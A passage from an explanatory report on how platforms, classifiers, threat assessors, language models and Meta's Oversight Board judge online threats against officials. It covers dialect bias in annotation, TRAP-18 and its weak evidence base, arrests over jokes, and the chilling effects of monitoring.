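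A more accurate model may reduce partisan gaps as well as overall errors. In Wang and colleagues' test, the gap between discussions about Republicans and Democrats was 1.6 wrongful flags per 1,000 comments for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with about eight or nine for the two weaker models. But GPT-4 Turbo's wrongful flags were more strongly associated with politics and conspiracy theories, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are evenly spread.

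The most direct remedy for dialect bias is to tell annotators about the dialect. In their 2019 experiment, Sap and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions. Without information about dialect, annotators said 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when they saw the likely dialect and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment didn't check whether they also began to excuse offensive tweets.

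The same remedy backfired with language models. *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* reports that when dialect information was added to prompts, the models assigned even more tweets in African American English to categories such as hate and abuse. A platform considering this remedy should therefore measure false positive rates before and after it changes the prompt.

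## How threat assessors judge danger and how classifiers compare

If a moderator reports the reply sent to the county clerk, the sheriff receives its text and perhaps a classifier's score. To judge whether the stranger who wrote it is likely to turn up at the clerk's house, the sheriff also needs to know about the stranger. Threat assessors gather that information, using methods the US Secret Service pioneered to protect presidents and other leaders. Schools now use versions of these methods too.

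### From first report to closed case

Fein and Vossekuil (1998), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, describe threat assessment for state and local police. A case begins when someone draws attention by writing to an official, phoning or turning up at the office, or when relatives, neighbours or other agencies report someone. The agency checks whether it already has a file on the person and decides whether to investigate. Fein and Vossekuil advise investigating every threat, even though they think most people who make threats pose no danger.

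Investigators start with a presumption based on what they already know. They presume that someone who has only shown an odd interest in an official is harmless, and they look for evidence to the contrary. If the person has also acquired a weapon, investigators presume the danger is real and look for an innocent explanation.

Assessors then gather facts about past violence, grievances, travel, weapons and recent losses such as a divorce or dismissal. They also check the original report, because an informant may be trying to get an enemy into trouble. Fein and Vossekuil put little weight on opinions, such as a relative's view on whether a man is the type to attack the mayor. A hotel receipt is more useful because it can show that he was in the city when the mayor spoke.

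Assessors work through a fixed set of questions, such as whether the person has followed an official or tried to get past security, whether the person is desperate, and whether people who know them worry about what they might do. Psychologists call this structured professional judgement. Assessors consider the same factors in every case but decide for themselves how much each one matters, instead of adding up points as they would on an actuarial scale. Their conclusion depends on the person's circumstances, so an assessor might decide that a man is unlikely to approach the official while he has a job and a stable home, but that the risk would rise if he lost them.

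If the danger seems real, the agency warns the target, usually tells the person being assessed that the behaviour has to stop, and stays in contact with that person and the people around them. It can do this without an arrest. CNA (2026), a research organisation, cites two large school studies in which police took action after only 1% and 1.8% of threat assessments.

The agency reviews the case until it decides the person no longer poses a threat, and it keeps the file for several years in case they reappear. Review matters because people change. According to CNA's *BTAM Lessons Learned From Incidents of Violence* (2026), assessors had cleared several attackers months before their attacks, and nobody reassessed them when new concerns arose. A classifier's score for a post can also go out of date, because it doesn't change when the writer loses his job or buys a gun.

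### People who threaten and people who attack

Fein and Vossekuil distinguish making a threat, which means communicating it, from posing one, which means having the motive and ability to attack. Their main evidence for this distinction is the Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study, which covered all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The researchers collected court, police, mental health and other records and interviewed 24 of the 83.

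None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand. Fewer than one in ten of the full group of 83 had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police. Yet two-thirds had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

A detector that searched officials' mail for direct threats would therefore have found none from the 43 attackers. It also would have had no access to the diaries or the family conversations, although some of those remarks would presumably be posts or group messages today.

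It is tempting to conclude that a threat is no warning sign at all. The study can't show this, because it had no comparison group of people who never attacked anyone. What a threat adds depends on how often other people make one:

odds of an attack after a threat = odds before it × (share of attackers who threaten ÷ share of non-attackers who threaten)

Suppose that one attacker in 20 directly threatens the target, which would fit the study, and that one member of the public in 10,000 does the same. A threat then multiplies the odds of an attack by 500, though those odds start out very low. Now suppose that one in five of the people the Secret Service is already investigating has made a threat. Within that group, a threat cuts the odds of an attack to a quarter. The shares for non-attackers are invented, but they show why a protective agency can treat threats as a poor guide while a platform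 that scans everybody's posts has good reason to look for them.

The study also leaves out people the police stopped early. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge that a prompt response to threats may have prevented some attacks, which would make threats look less dangerous than they are.

Its findings may not apply to county clerks, because presidents were the targets in 25 of the 74 incidents, state or city officials were the targets in only two, and nearly all the cases predate social media. The Secret Service could in principle supply newer evidence, but it releases no information on threats to the people it protects or on its investigations of those threats (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Much of the later research concerns extremists who attacked alone, whatever their target.

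### Leakage and TRAP-18

Threat assessors use the term "leakage" for telling a third party, or posting, that one intends to attack. Leakage is one of the signs in the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, a checklist that the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed for people who might commit ideological violence alone. It has eight warning behaviours, which tend to appear late, and ten longer-term characteristics. A single post can show some of the warning behaviours, but assessors need other evidence to identify most of them.

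| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Can one post show it? | Other evidence an assessor would seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Planning or preparing an attack | Only if the writer describes the preparations | Weapon purchases, travel, searches for an address |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause | No | Months of posts, messages and visits |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a soldier for a cause or as a successor to earlier attackers | Sometimes | Photographs, writings, reports from friends |
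| Novel aggression | A first act of violence that tests whether the person is capable of it | Rarely | Police records, reports from acquaintances |
| Energy burst | A rise in activity connected with the target | No | Dated posts, contacts and journeys |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intended attack | Yes | Relatives, colleagues, private messages |
| Last resort | A belief that violence is the only option left and must happen soon | Sometimes | Recent losses, farewells, giving away possessions |
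| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or the police | Yes | Calls, letters and earlier messages |

The longer-term characteristics are a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that frames it, failure to join an extremist or other group, dependence on an online community, thwarted career goals, changes in thinking and emotion, failure to form a lasting sexual relationship, mental disorder, unusual creativity, and a history of criminal violence. A post may reveal a grievance or an ideology. For most of the other characteristics, an assessor needs medical, employment or police records, or information from someone who knows the writer.

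Longer texts contain much more evidence. Kupper and Meloy applied the checklist to 30 manifestos by lone offenders who had planned or committed attacks. They could code 17 of the 18 items from language alone, and each manifesto showed between two and seven warning behaviours. But a manifesto is written to explain an attack, whereas the 17-word reply to the clerk may only be about slow counting.

### Evidence for TRAP-18

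*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 studies of six checklists and scales. Thirteen of the studies concerned TRAP-18, and four of those tested whether people who had committed extremist violence showed more of its 18 signs than people who hadn't.

| People in the study | Correlation with violence | 95% interval |
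|---|---|---|
| 80 Islamist extremists | 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.75 |
| 58 far-right extremists | 0.65 | 0.47 to 0.78 |
| 44 homeless people with severe mental illness | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 56 extremists of various ideologies | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.45 |
| All 238 | 0.62 | 0.35 to 0.79 |

The pooled figure for TRAP-18 is surprisingly high compared with that for the HCR-20, a common checklist for violence risk in psychiatric settings, which reaches about 0.40. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues suspect that biased samples or overfitting may have inflated the TRAP-18 result. Results also vary across the four studies far more than chance would explain.

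In every study in the review, the outcomes were already known. A coder who knows that a man later killed someone may count an old remark as leakage, even though it would have seemed trivial at the time. No researcher assessed people first and then waited to see what they did, so there is no direct evidence that TRAP-18 predicts violence.

Only two people in the group of 44 had committed extremist violence. Both had more signs than any of the other 42, which gives a perfect AUC of 1. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violent person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one.) A third violent person with a score in the middle of the non-violent group would have lowered the AUC to about 0.83.

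The other three studies relied on public sources, such as news reports. This is a serious limitation, because when Brugh and colleagues coded 77 extremists from such sources, they had to leave half the items blank in the average case. Another comparison, between attackers and people whose attacks were thwarted, partly measures the quality of police work. Five signs differed significantly between those groups, and two of them were more common in the thwarted group.

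Ordinary practitioners may also apply such checklists less consistently than researchers. With a similar tool called ERG22+, two researchers reached an average kappa of 0.93, but 33 trained practitioners reached only 0.47 on one case and 0.59 on another. Everyone in the review's samples was an adult, and nearly all were men. Winter, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) have since studied young people, a group the earlier studies left out, in *TRAP-18 and young people*, written for Australia's Department of Home Affairs.

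*Seeing through Troubled Water* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that prevention becomes less accurate when assessors confuse extremist beliefs with extremist actions, and that behavioural signs such as those in TRAP-18 seem able to identify people who are planning attacks. The first claim is persuasive, since far more people hold violent opinions than act on them, but the second needs prospective evidence. Until then, assessors have better grounds for using TRAP-18 as a checklist than as a measure of probability.

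### One reply, two methods

A classifier scores the reply to the clerk almost instantly. The score of 0.62 from the earlier example is above a threshold of 0.5, so the reply goes to a moderator and the classifier does no further analysis.

An assessor would start with the same words. Because the reply is public, it could count both as a direct threat to the clerk and as leakage to everyone else who reads it. The assessor would mark most of the other signs as unknown and try to find out who wrote the reply.

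Suppose the writer used his own name, lives 900 miles away and has sent similar jibes to a dozen officials. When a deputy phones, the writer is embarrassed and apologises, and his sister confirms that he is at home recovering from surgery. The assessor finds no fixation on this clerk and no sign of planning, so she closes the case but keeps the file.

Suppose instead that he lives four miles from the clerk. He has posted about her every day for three weeks, and twice as often since Sunday. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded his car outside her house on two nights. His brother says he has talked about "stopping the count", and he bought a rifle on Monday. He may have a good reason for the rifle, but investigators following Fein and Vossekuil would presume he was dangerous until they established one, and would warn the clerk at once.

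The classifier's score is 0.62 in both cases. If the second man had never replied to the clerk, the classifier would have nothing to score, and the sheriff would depend on a call from the man's brother.

### The language of people who turn violent

The two imagined writers used identical words, but people who go on to attack might still write differently on average. To find out, researchers need threats with known outcomes, and those outcomes are hard to interpret. If police arrest a man on his way to the clerk's house, his message enters the records as a threat he didn't carry out, even though he intended to.

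One way around this problem is to study manifestos. In *Is There a Language of Terrorists?*, Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse (2025) analysed fifteen manifestos of varying extremity. They looked for signs of identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group that can make people willing to die for it. Fifteen texts are enough to develop a theory but far too few to estimate how often such language precedes violence. Also, unlike threats, manifestos usually address the public rather than the victim.

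Forum posts are closer to what platforms have to judge. *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (Scrivens and Chermak, 2025) describes several years of research on Stormfront, the white supremacist forum. In one part of this work, summarised in GNET's *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism Among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (2022), researchers coded 3,000 posts for ideology, personal grievances and efforts to mobilise people for violence. The posts came from violent extremists, non-violent extremists and a general sample of the forum. Ideological posts against out-groups were common in all three, so a detector that treated hostility as a sign of danger would flag many people who had harmed nobody.

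Patterns over time may be more useful. GNET's *Examining Online Behaviours Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists During Peak Posting Days* (2024) compares the busiest days with ordinary ones, and *Differentiating Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* tests whether users' join dates and posting volume predict which of them were violent. A classifier that scores one post at a time can't use either pattern. Both studies measure whether the user was violent, not whether they carried out a threat in a particular post.

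Marcus (2026), in *Prick Us, Do We not Bleed?*, attempts the harder task of finding genuine leakage, using more than 200,000 posts on X. Marcus warns that extremist communities produce so many idle threats and unserious discussions that real warnings are hard to find among the false positives from simple language-based methods. Braddock (2025), in *Using Deep Learning Neural Networks to Predict Violent vs. Nonviolent Extremist Behaviors*, starts from the similar difficulty that extremist attitudes and violent behaviour are sometimes related but rarely occur together.

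### Language models and trained assessors

A developer could give a language model the whole case file instead of a single post. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, using the disguised file of a real man with severe paranoid psychosis. They gave ChatGPT-4o a 2,430-word guide to TRAP-18 and 2,850 words of case material. One trained coder took three hours to rate the case and another took two and a half hours, while the model took less than two minutes.

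The model and both coders agreed on all eight warning behaviours. They found fixation, leakage and a direct threat, and marked the other five absent. They agreed less on the longer-term characteristics, where kappa was 0.58 between the two coders, 0.62 between the model and one coder, and 0.23 between the model and the other coder.

The perfect agreement on warning behaviours did not hold when Acklin and colleagues ran the same material five times. The model missed fixation once, added identification once and added last resort once. A false "last resort" could turn a routine inquiry into an emergency. The instructions also told the model to mark a sign absent unless the evidence for it was clear. Under that rule, the stranger who replied to the clerk would appear to have hardly any warning signs, because nobody had looked into him yet. Meloy, who owns TRAP-18 and earns income from it, co-wrote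 the paper.

Other researchers have compared models with people on shorter or invented material. For *Efficacy of Utilizing Large Language Models to Detect Public Threat Posted Online*, Kwon and Kim (2024) used post titles from a Korean online community. For *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini rate fictional offenders using the HCR-20 framework. In *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?*, Riedman describes a dissertation that tested six language models on school threats.

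| Test | Material | Result | Scored against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and Kim | 20 threats and 500 harmless titles | GPT-4 identified all the threats and 97.9% of the harmless titles | Labels |
| Acklin and colleagues | One real case | Full agreement on warning behaviours, with some changes in later runs | Two trained coders |
| Farber | Ten invented cases | Average risk of 3.4 out of 5 from the models and 2.8 from the experts | Three criminologists |
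| Riedman | Six invented school threats | Average severity within one point of the officers' | 245 police officers |

None of these tests used later violence as the outcome. In Farber's study, the models emphasised past offences and other fixed facts, while the criminologists gave more weight to recent improvement. Either group could be right, but the offenders were fictional, so there is no later conduct to check the judgments against.

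In Riedman's test, the models' ratings also varied less than the officers', which is an advantage because the response to a teenager's message shouldn't depend on who is on duty. But the models could agree with one another, match the officers' average and still be wrong. Even specialists find such judgements hard, according to Education Week's *Assessing Shooting Threats Is a Matter of Life or Death* (2021), which reports on a survey of 229 senior law-enforcement officials. Riedman's test also used only six scenarios, so the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that models and officers judge alike.

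Most of the models in these tests are now old, and current ones would probably follow the coding rules more reliably. Researchers would still need data on outcomes to show that the models' ratings predict anything.

### What calibration to violence would require

Even if a classifier's scores are perfectly calibrated to annotators' labels, the probability that the writer of a post will attack depends on two further numbers:

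P(attack | score) = P(attack | threat) × P(threat | score) + P(attack | no threat) × P(no threat | score)

Here a "threat" is a message that annotators would label as one, and the equation assumes that, once the label is known, the score adds no information about violence. If one in 5,000 people who write labelled threats goes on to attack, and one in a million of the others does, the person who wrote the reply to the clerk, which scored 0.62, has about a one in 8,000 chance of attacking. If the first figure is instead one in 500, the chance is about one in 800. The classifier's F1 and its calibration to the labels would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which figure is right.

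To measure the link between classifier scores and violence, researchers would have to score a representative set of posts, identify the writers and follow them for a fixed period, such as a year. They would record who attacked, who approached the target with a weapon and who did neither. If one in 5,000 people who write threats went on to attack, even a sample of 50,000 of them would include only about ten attackers. The estimate would still be rough, because the 95% interval around a count of ten runs from about five to 18.

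Police responses would complicate the results. If a high score leads to a police visit that dissuades someone from attacking, the score will look like a false alarm. Researchers would need to record every intervention, as well as steps toward an attack, such as buying a weapon or driving to the target's home. They can't ethically leave apparently dangerous people alone to see what happens. They could ask assessors to rate old files without knowing the outcomes, which would reduce hindsight bias but not remove the effects of past visits.

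Schools may be more practical places to collect such data, because they assess many threats and can follow the pupils afterwards. *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026), an article in *Law and Human Behavior*, examines whether the classification of a threat and the school's safety measures matter for later violence. Later violence is the right outcome to study, although pupils who threaten classmates may differ greatly from adults who threaten election officials.

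### Sorting cases for human review

Developers can reply that this demands too much of a classifier, which only has to help people decide what to read first. No agency can investigate every angry post, so the classifier needs to rank the more worrying ones higher. That ranking would be just as good if all its probabilities were a hundred times too large. K-12 Dive, an education news site, quotes a study of school threats that takes this position, suggesting that AI is likely to work best as part of a system that includes human judgement. The people in that system would have many unclear cases to judge. Peterson, Densley and colleagues, in *An Exploration of K–12 School Shooting Threats in the United States*, examined 1,000 threats and found that in 40% of cases it was unclear whether the threat was real or a joke.

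The argument is strong for messages that somebody would have to read anyway. If a clerk's office receives 10,000 replies and two people can read 500 of them, ranking them by wording is far better than reading them in order of arrival.

A classifier is weaker when the purpose is to find dangerous people. Because it ranks messages by wording, it puts a furious man who will never act above a polite one who asks what time the clerk gets home. It also can't help with cases that involve no threatening message, which the Exceptional Case Study suggests include many of the most serious. An agency that buys a classifier still needs a phone line for worried relatives and staff to follow up on their reports.

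The order in which people see the evidence also matters. Acklin and colleagues recommend that an assessor rate the case independently before consulting the model, which should help keep the model's output from influencing the assessor's judgement. A queue sorted by threat score reverses this order, because reviewers see the model's ranking before they assess the case.

A model used to sort cases can also end up deciding them. Riedman suggests that language models could be the sole assessor in rural or poorly funded schools that lack trained experts. A close match with police officers' average ratings of six invented threats is not enough to justify that role.

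To test a classifier as a sorting tool without waiting for attacks, an agency could run it on the first message from each case closed over several years, then check how high it ranked the cases that assessors judged serious after a full investigation. This would still measure agreement with human judgment, but the assessors would have known about the writer's travel, weapons and family, while ThreatCore's annotators had only the text.

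## What happens to speech when jokes are treated as threats

A wrong flag does little harm until somebody acts on it. In April 2025 a Facebook user in the Philippines accused a congressman, Elizaldy Co, of putting a private jet in his children's names. The caption ended with a Tagalog phrase that Meta translated as "We will hunt you down". Two classifiers flagged the post, one for violence and one for possible harm to young people, but Meta's software gave neither flag priority and no moderator followed them up. The post stayed online, with no penalty for its author, and drew more than 1.7 million views. Linguists consulted for the Oversight Board's *Corruption Claims Involving Politician's Children* later read the phrase as "We will not leave you alone", so the software had raised a false alarm.

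When a flag has consequences, the platform may show the post to fewer people, delete it, or restrict or close the account, and the police may visit or arrest the author. Reduced reach is the hardest of these to trace, because the author may never learn of it. The others leave records, and in many of those cases a person made the decisive mistake.

### Two jokes that ended in arrest

Larry Bushart, a 61-year-old retired police officer, spent 37 days in a Tennessee jail for posting a meme someone else had made. His bail was $2 million. In September 2025, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Bushart posted several memes under a Facebook notice about a vigil in nearby Perry County. One showed Donald Trump with the words "We have to get over it", which Trump had said after a shooting at Perry High School in Iowa. The meme's maker had added "This seems relevant today…".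 The Tennessee county has a Perry County High School, and the sheriff, Nick Weems, said residents feared an attack on it.

No software was involved, and it's doubtful that the sheriff misread the meme. Rico (2026) reports in *Tenn. man jailed over Charlie Kirk post wins $835,000 settlement* that Weems said he knew it referred to a school in Iowa. He argued that Bushart knew it would frighten local people and wanted it to. There is little evidence that it did. According to FIRE's *Larry Bushart v. Perry County*, the school district had no records of any alarm, such as letters to parents or messages from worried students. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, represented Bushart, so this is one side's account, but a panic about a school would normally leave some record there.

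The sheriff's argument resembles the recklessness standard for true threats, but that standard applies only to statements that convey a threat. A politician who remarks on a past shooting isn't announcing a new one, even if some readers confuse the two schools.

The authorities dropped the felony charge in October 2025. By then Bushart had lost his job and missed the birth of his granddaughter. He sued in December for retaliation, false arrest and malicious prosecution, among other claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Officer Jailed Over Charlie Kirk Response Sues Sheriff* (2025). In May 2026 he accepted $835,000, or about $22,600 for each day in jail. Bloomberg Government's *Tennessee Sheriff Settles False Arrest Suit Over Kirk Post* (2026) reports that the defendants did not have to admit wrongdoing. Because the case settled, it produced no ruling that would bind other sheriffs,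 though the cost may make them hesitate.

People made every decision in Britain's "Twitter joke trial", the prosecution of Paul Chambers for his tweet about blowing up an airport. According to the High Court's judgment, an off-duty airport manager found the tweet while searching for the airport's name. A colleague graded the threat as not credible but passed it on, and the police arrested Chambers a week after he posted it. An officer then recorded that the tweet appeared to be a foolish joke meant for friends. Prosecutors still went ahead, and the High Court cleared Chambers two and a half years after the tweet.

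### School software and the police

The closest evidence of automated flags leading to arrests comes from American schools. Thousands of districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to monitor what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Most of this writing isn't political, but the arrests show how quickly a flag can reach the police.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends teased her about her tan in an online chat and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the chat, and she was arrested before the morning was over. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept them from talking to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for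 eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to see a psychologist for an evaluation.

The software mistook the joke for a threat, which is understandable because the sentence names an action, a group of victims and a day. A system that sends messages to a human reviewer should probably flag it. The more serious failure came afterwards, when adults who could have read the teasing treated the message as a crime. A Tennessee law passed that year required any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to the police immediately, which may have discouraged the adults from waiting. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment".

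In another case that began with automated detection, Snapchat's system flagged a teenage girl's joke about school shootings in a private story, and the company alerted the FBI. Officers arrested her at school within hours, according to her lawyer.

Figures on false alarms are rare because the companies don't publish them. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, and homework had caused more than 200. Precision was therefore a little over a third, but the alerts also covered nudity and self-harm, so the figure for threats alone could be higher or lower. Officials there say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven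 alerts. The figures don't show how many of those pupils were in danger.

Student journalists and artists in Lawrence sued the district in August 2025, alleging unconstitutional surveillance. The district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar program. A federal judge ruled that the district had unlawfully failed to answer the students' requests for records about the switch (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*). A later order required the district to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*). Both orders concern access to records, not whether the monitoring is lawful.

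### How Meta judges figurative threats

The best public record of how a platform handles political threats comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but can reject its broader recommendations. Sometimes Meta concedes its error as soon as the Board asks about a post, and the Board publishes a short summary.

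| Post | Who made the contested decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| India, meme with a sword (2020) | Facebook staff removed it after a partner organisation's report | Board ordered it restored, by a majority |
| Iran, "marg bar Khamenei" (2022) | A human moderator removed it | Board found no threat |
| Peru, "we" will hang the president (2022) | Not disclosed | Meta conceded the error |
| Japan, "drop dead" (2024) | Two human moderators judged it a violation | Board found no threat |
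| Peru, bloodied photo of an activist (2024) | A human moderator left it up | Board found a veiled threat |
| Ethiopia, Pakistan, Ukraine and Italy (2025) | Not disclosed | Meta conceded all four errors |

In the Iranian case, a user posted a cartoon of the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with a slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei" but that protesters commonly use to mean "down with Khamenei". The moderator who removed it correctly followed Meta's internal guidance, which was itself mistaken. The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) rejects any universal rule for such phrases and holds that their meaning depends on language, target and circumstances. The same words about Salman Rushdie would be a credible threat, because a religious decree calls for his death and an attacker had recently tried to kill him. "Death to" a politician during the January 2021 riot at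 the US Capitol would also be different, since politicians there were in danger and English speakers don't generally use the phrase as a slogan.

The removal kept the author from creating posts or comments for seven days and from posting in groups for 30 days. Meta restored the post more than a month after it first appeared. By then, the official day of compulsory hijab that the author was protesting had passed. Meta also cancelled the penalty on the account, but the restrictions had already expired.

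Meta defends itself in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader* by saying it has a "limited ability to know someone's intent". That is a reasonable objection to asking thousands of moderators to guess what speakers are thinking. But the Board's test relies mostly on how people use a phrase in a particular country, which a company can research in advance and include in its guidance.

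Moderators' knowledge of a language doesn't help if the rules prevent them from using it. In January 2024, a user of Threads, another Meta platform, replied to a post about a fundraising scandal in Japan by calling Prime Minister Fumio Kishida a tax evader and telling him to "drop dead". The reply included the word "hah", and it got no likes and one report. A moderator removed it three weeks later, and another rejected the appeal. Both spoke Japanese and knew the political background, according to the Oversight Board's *New Decision Protects Political Speech Critical of Outgoing Japanese Prime Minister*. But Meta doesn't let its ordinary moderators assess whether a threat is intended or credible. They have to remove any post that calls for the death of someone at high risk.

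Meta has an argument for being this strict, since an assassin killed Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister, in 2022, and misjudging a threat against a head of government could be disastrous. The Board nevertheless found that Japanese speakers widely use the phrase to express dislike, and it took "hah" as further evidence that this writer meant it that way. It asked Meta to allow non-serious threats against politicians where local usage supports that reading.

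Sometimes a writer says that a threat is a metaphor. The Oversight Board's *Metaphorical statement against the president of Peru* describes a case from November 2022, in which a Peruvian user wrote that "we" would hang President Pedro Castillo, like Mussolini, and added that this was a metaphor for Congress suspending him. Congress removed Castillo about two weeks later. After the Board raised the case, Meta accepted that the user meant impeachment. The impeachment debate is better evidence for that reading than the disclaimer, because someone who wanted to frighten Castillo could have added the same disclaimer.

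*Protest in India against France* contains the Oversight Board's most detailed list of context factors. The post in this case showed a television character with a sheathed sword, and its text said that the sword should come out if a "kafir" (a term for a non-believer) speaks against the Prophet. Its hashtags attacked President Emmanuel Macron and called for a boycott of French products. Facebook removed the post as a veiled threat. The majority of the Board thought violence unlikely because the target was broad, the harm was vague and not imminent, the author had no evident influence over others, and the post gave no time or place.

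A minority answered that recent killings over blasphemy in France made the threat realistic, and that Facebook shouldn't wait for imminent violence before removing posts that intimidate people for speaking. The majority was probably right about this post, because its target was so broad that few people would have felt singled out. The minority's argument is much stronger when the message names one person.

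Meta has continued to make similar mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) covers four posts from July and August 2025. In one, an Ethiopian user wrote that Eritrea's leader "should be eliminated". Meta first treated this as a death threat, then as a call for his removal from office. In another, a Pakistani user wrote about officials who took bribes. Meta's English translation had the user asking God to "drown those bastards", but a corrected translation says "damn" instead of "drown". A moderator or classifier relying on the first translation would have been assessing a mistranslation as a threat.

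### Veiled threats and the people allowed to judge them

For veiled threats, unlike explicit ones, Meta's rules require both a threat signal and a context signal. The threat signal can be a coded statement that is made in retaliation, refers to past violence, or acts as a threatening call to action. The context signal can be local experts' judgment that violence may be imminent, or a report from the target. According to Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025), only specialist teams apply this test, and only to posts escalated to them.

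Suppose the county clerk reports the reply in which a stranger offers to come by her house and help her count. The words "Keep finding ballots and" make the visit sound like retaliation, which could supply the threat signal, and her report supplies the context signal. The test wouldn't flag the joke from her friend in the bowling league, because she wouldn't report it. But the stranger's reply has to reach a specialist first. An ordinary moderator who looked for a method of violence would find none and probably leave the reply up.

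In July 2024 a member of La Resistencia, a group that has attacked activists and journalists, posted a portrait of a well-known Peruvian human rights defender, altered to show blood running down her face. The caption accused campaigning organisations of financial wrongdoing and of encouraging violent protests. A moderator found no violation. When Meta reviewed the post again, it suggested that the picture, which didn't show her hands, meant she had "blood on her hands". In *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, the Oversight Board unanimously called the post a veiled threat because her face was identifiable and the group had a record of violence.

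In these cases, Meta's moderation is both too strict and too lenient. Moderators who look for violent words and a target remove slogans that frighten nobody and miss a bloodied portrait with no violent words. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Sending more posts to people with local knowledge could reduce both, but would cost much more.

### Appeals and restored posts

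Appeals are supposed to correct such mistakes, but software often determines whether anyone reads them. Meta's systems closed the Iranian author's appeal without review, and did the same with a user's appeal against leaving up the picture of the Peruvian activist. The Board asked Meta to change how it ranks appeals so that the software gives more weight to protest and other speech of public interest.

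Meta can also leave up a post that breaks its rules if the post is newsworthy. It did so only 68 times worldwide in the year to June 2022, so the exception can't have protected more than a tiny fraction of protest posts.

The Board's cases can't be used to estimate how often Meta is wrong, because the Board chooses posts that raise a problem. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports Meta's own counts for the third quarter of 2025, which were about 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than half a million a day in total. These counts cover every rule, including those on spam and nudity, so political jokes may account for only a small share.

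The Board has asked Meta to publish a yearly assessment of veiled threats, including how often it wrongly removes political speech and how often it leaves up threats to human rights defenders. Meta replied that accuracy is hard to assess when each decision depends on local circumstances. That is a real difficulty, but specialists could independently judge the same sample of posts, and even their disagreements would be informative. Meta has also told the Board that it doesn't track how many posts it reviews as possible veiled threats, so it doesn't have the total needed to calculate an error rate.

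### Whether monitoring makes people say less

Speech is lost when posts are removed, and more may be lost if people stop posting after seeing what happens to others. This chilling effect is hard to measure because unwritten posts leave no record. Most of the best-known evidence concerns government surveillance, not threat detection.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison. The timing suggests that fear of surveillance was a cause, but interest in terrorism can also fall for other reasons, and a drop in reading doesn't show that people also posted fewer opinions.

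In the experiment reported in *Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016), some of the 255 participants read a reminder that the government may monitor online activity. All of them then saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes and said how willing they would be to respond. Among people who considered surveillance justified, those who had read the reminder were less willing to speak up when they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The effect depended on people's attitudes and on what they believed others thought. The study measured only what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do on their own accounts.

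Neither study shows how many people would decide not to post a joke about a politician because a classifier might flag it. The effect could be small if they don't know the classifier exists. A publicised arrest such as Bushart's may deter more people than thousands of unpublicised post removals, but that is a guess.

### Speech that threats suppress

Threats also silence people. In the Pew Research Center's *Online Harassment 2017*, a survey of 4,248 US adults, 27% said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed online, and 13% said they had stopped using an online service for that reason. Harassment is broader than threats, and the figures are self-reported, but they measure only the effect of seeing others harassed, and the targets themselves have stronger reasons to stop posting.

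When the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, surveyed local election officials in early 2024, 38% said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their work. The survey figure doesn't show how many of them spoke less in public as a result. A clerk who receives such messages might carry on as before, or she might stop posting vote counts and answering questions in public.

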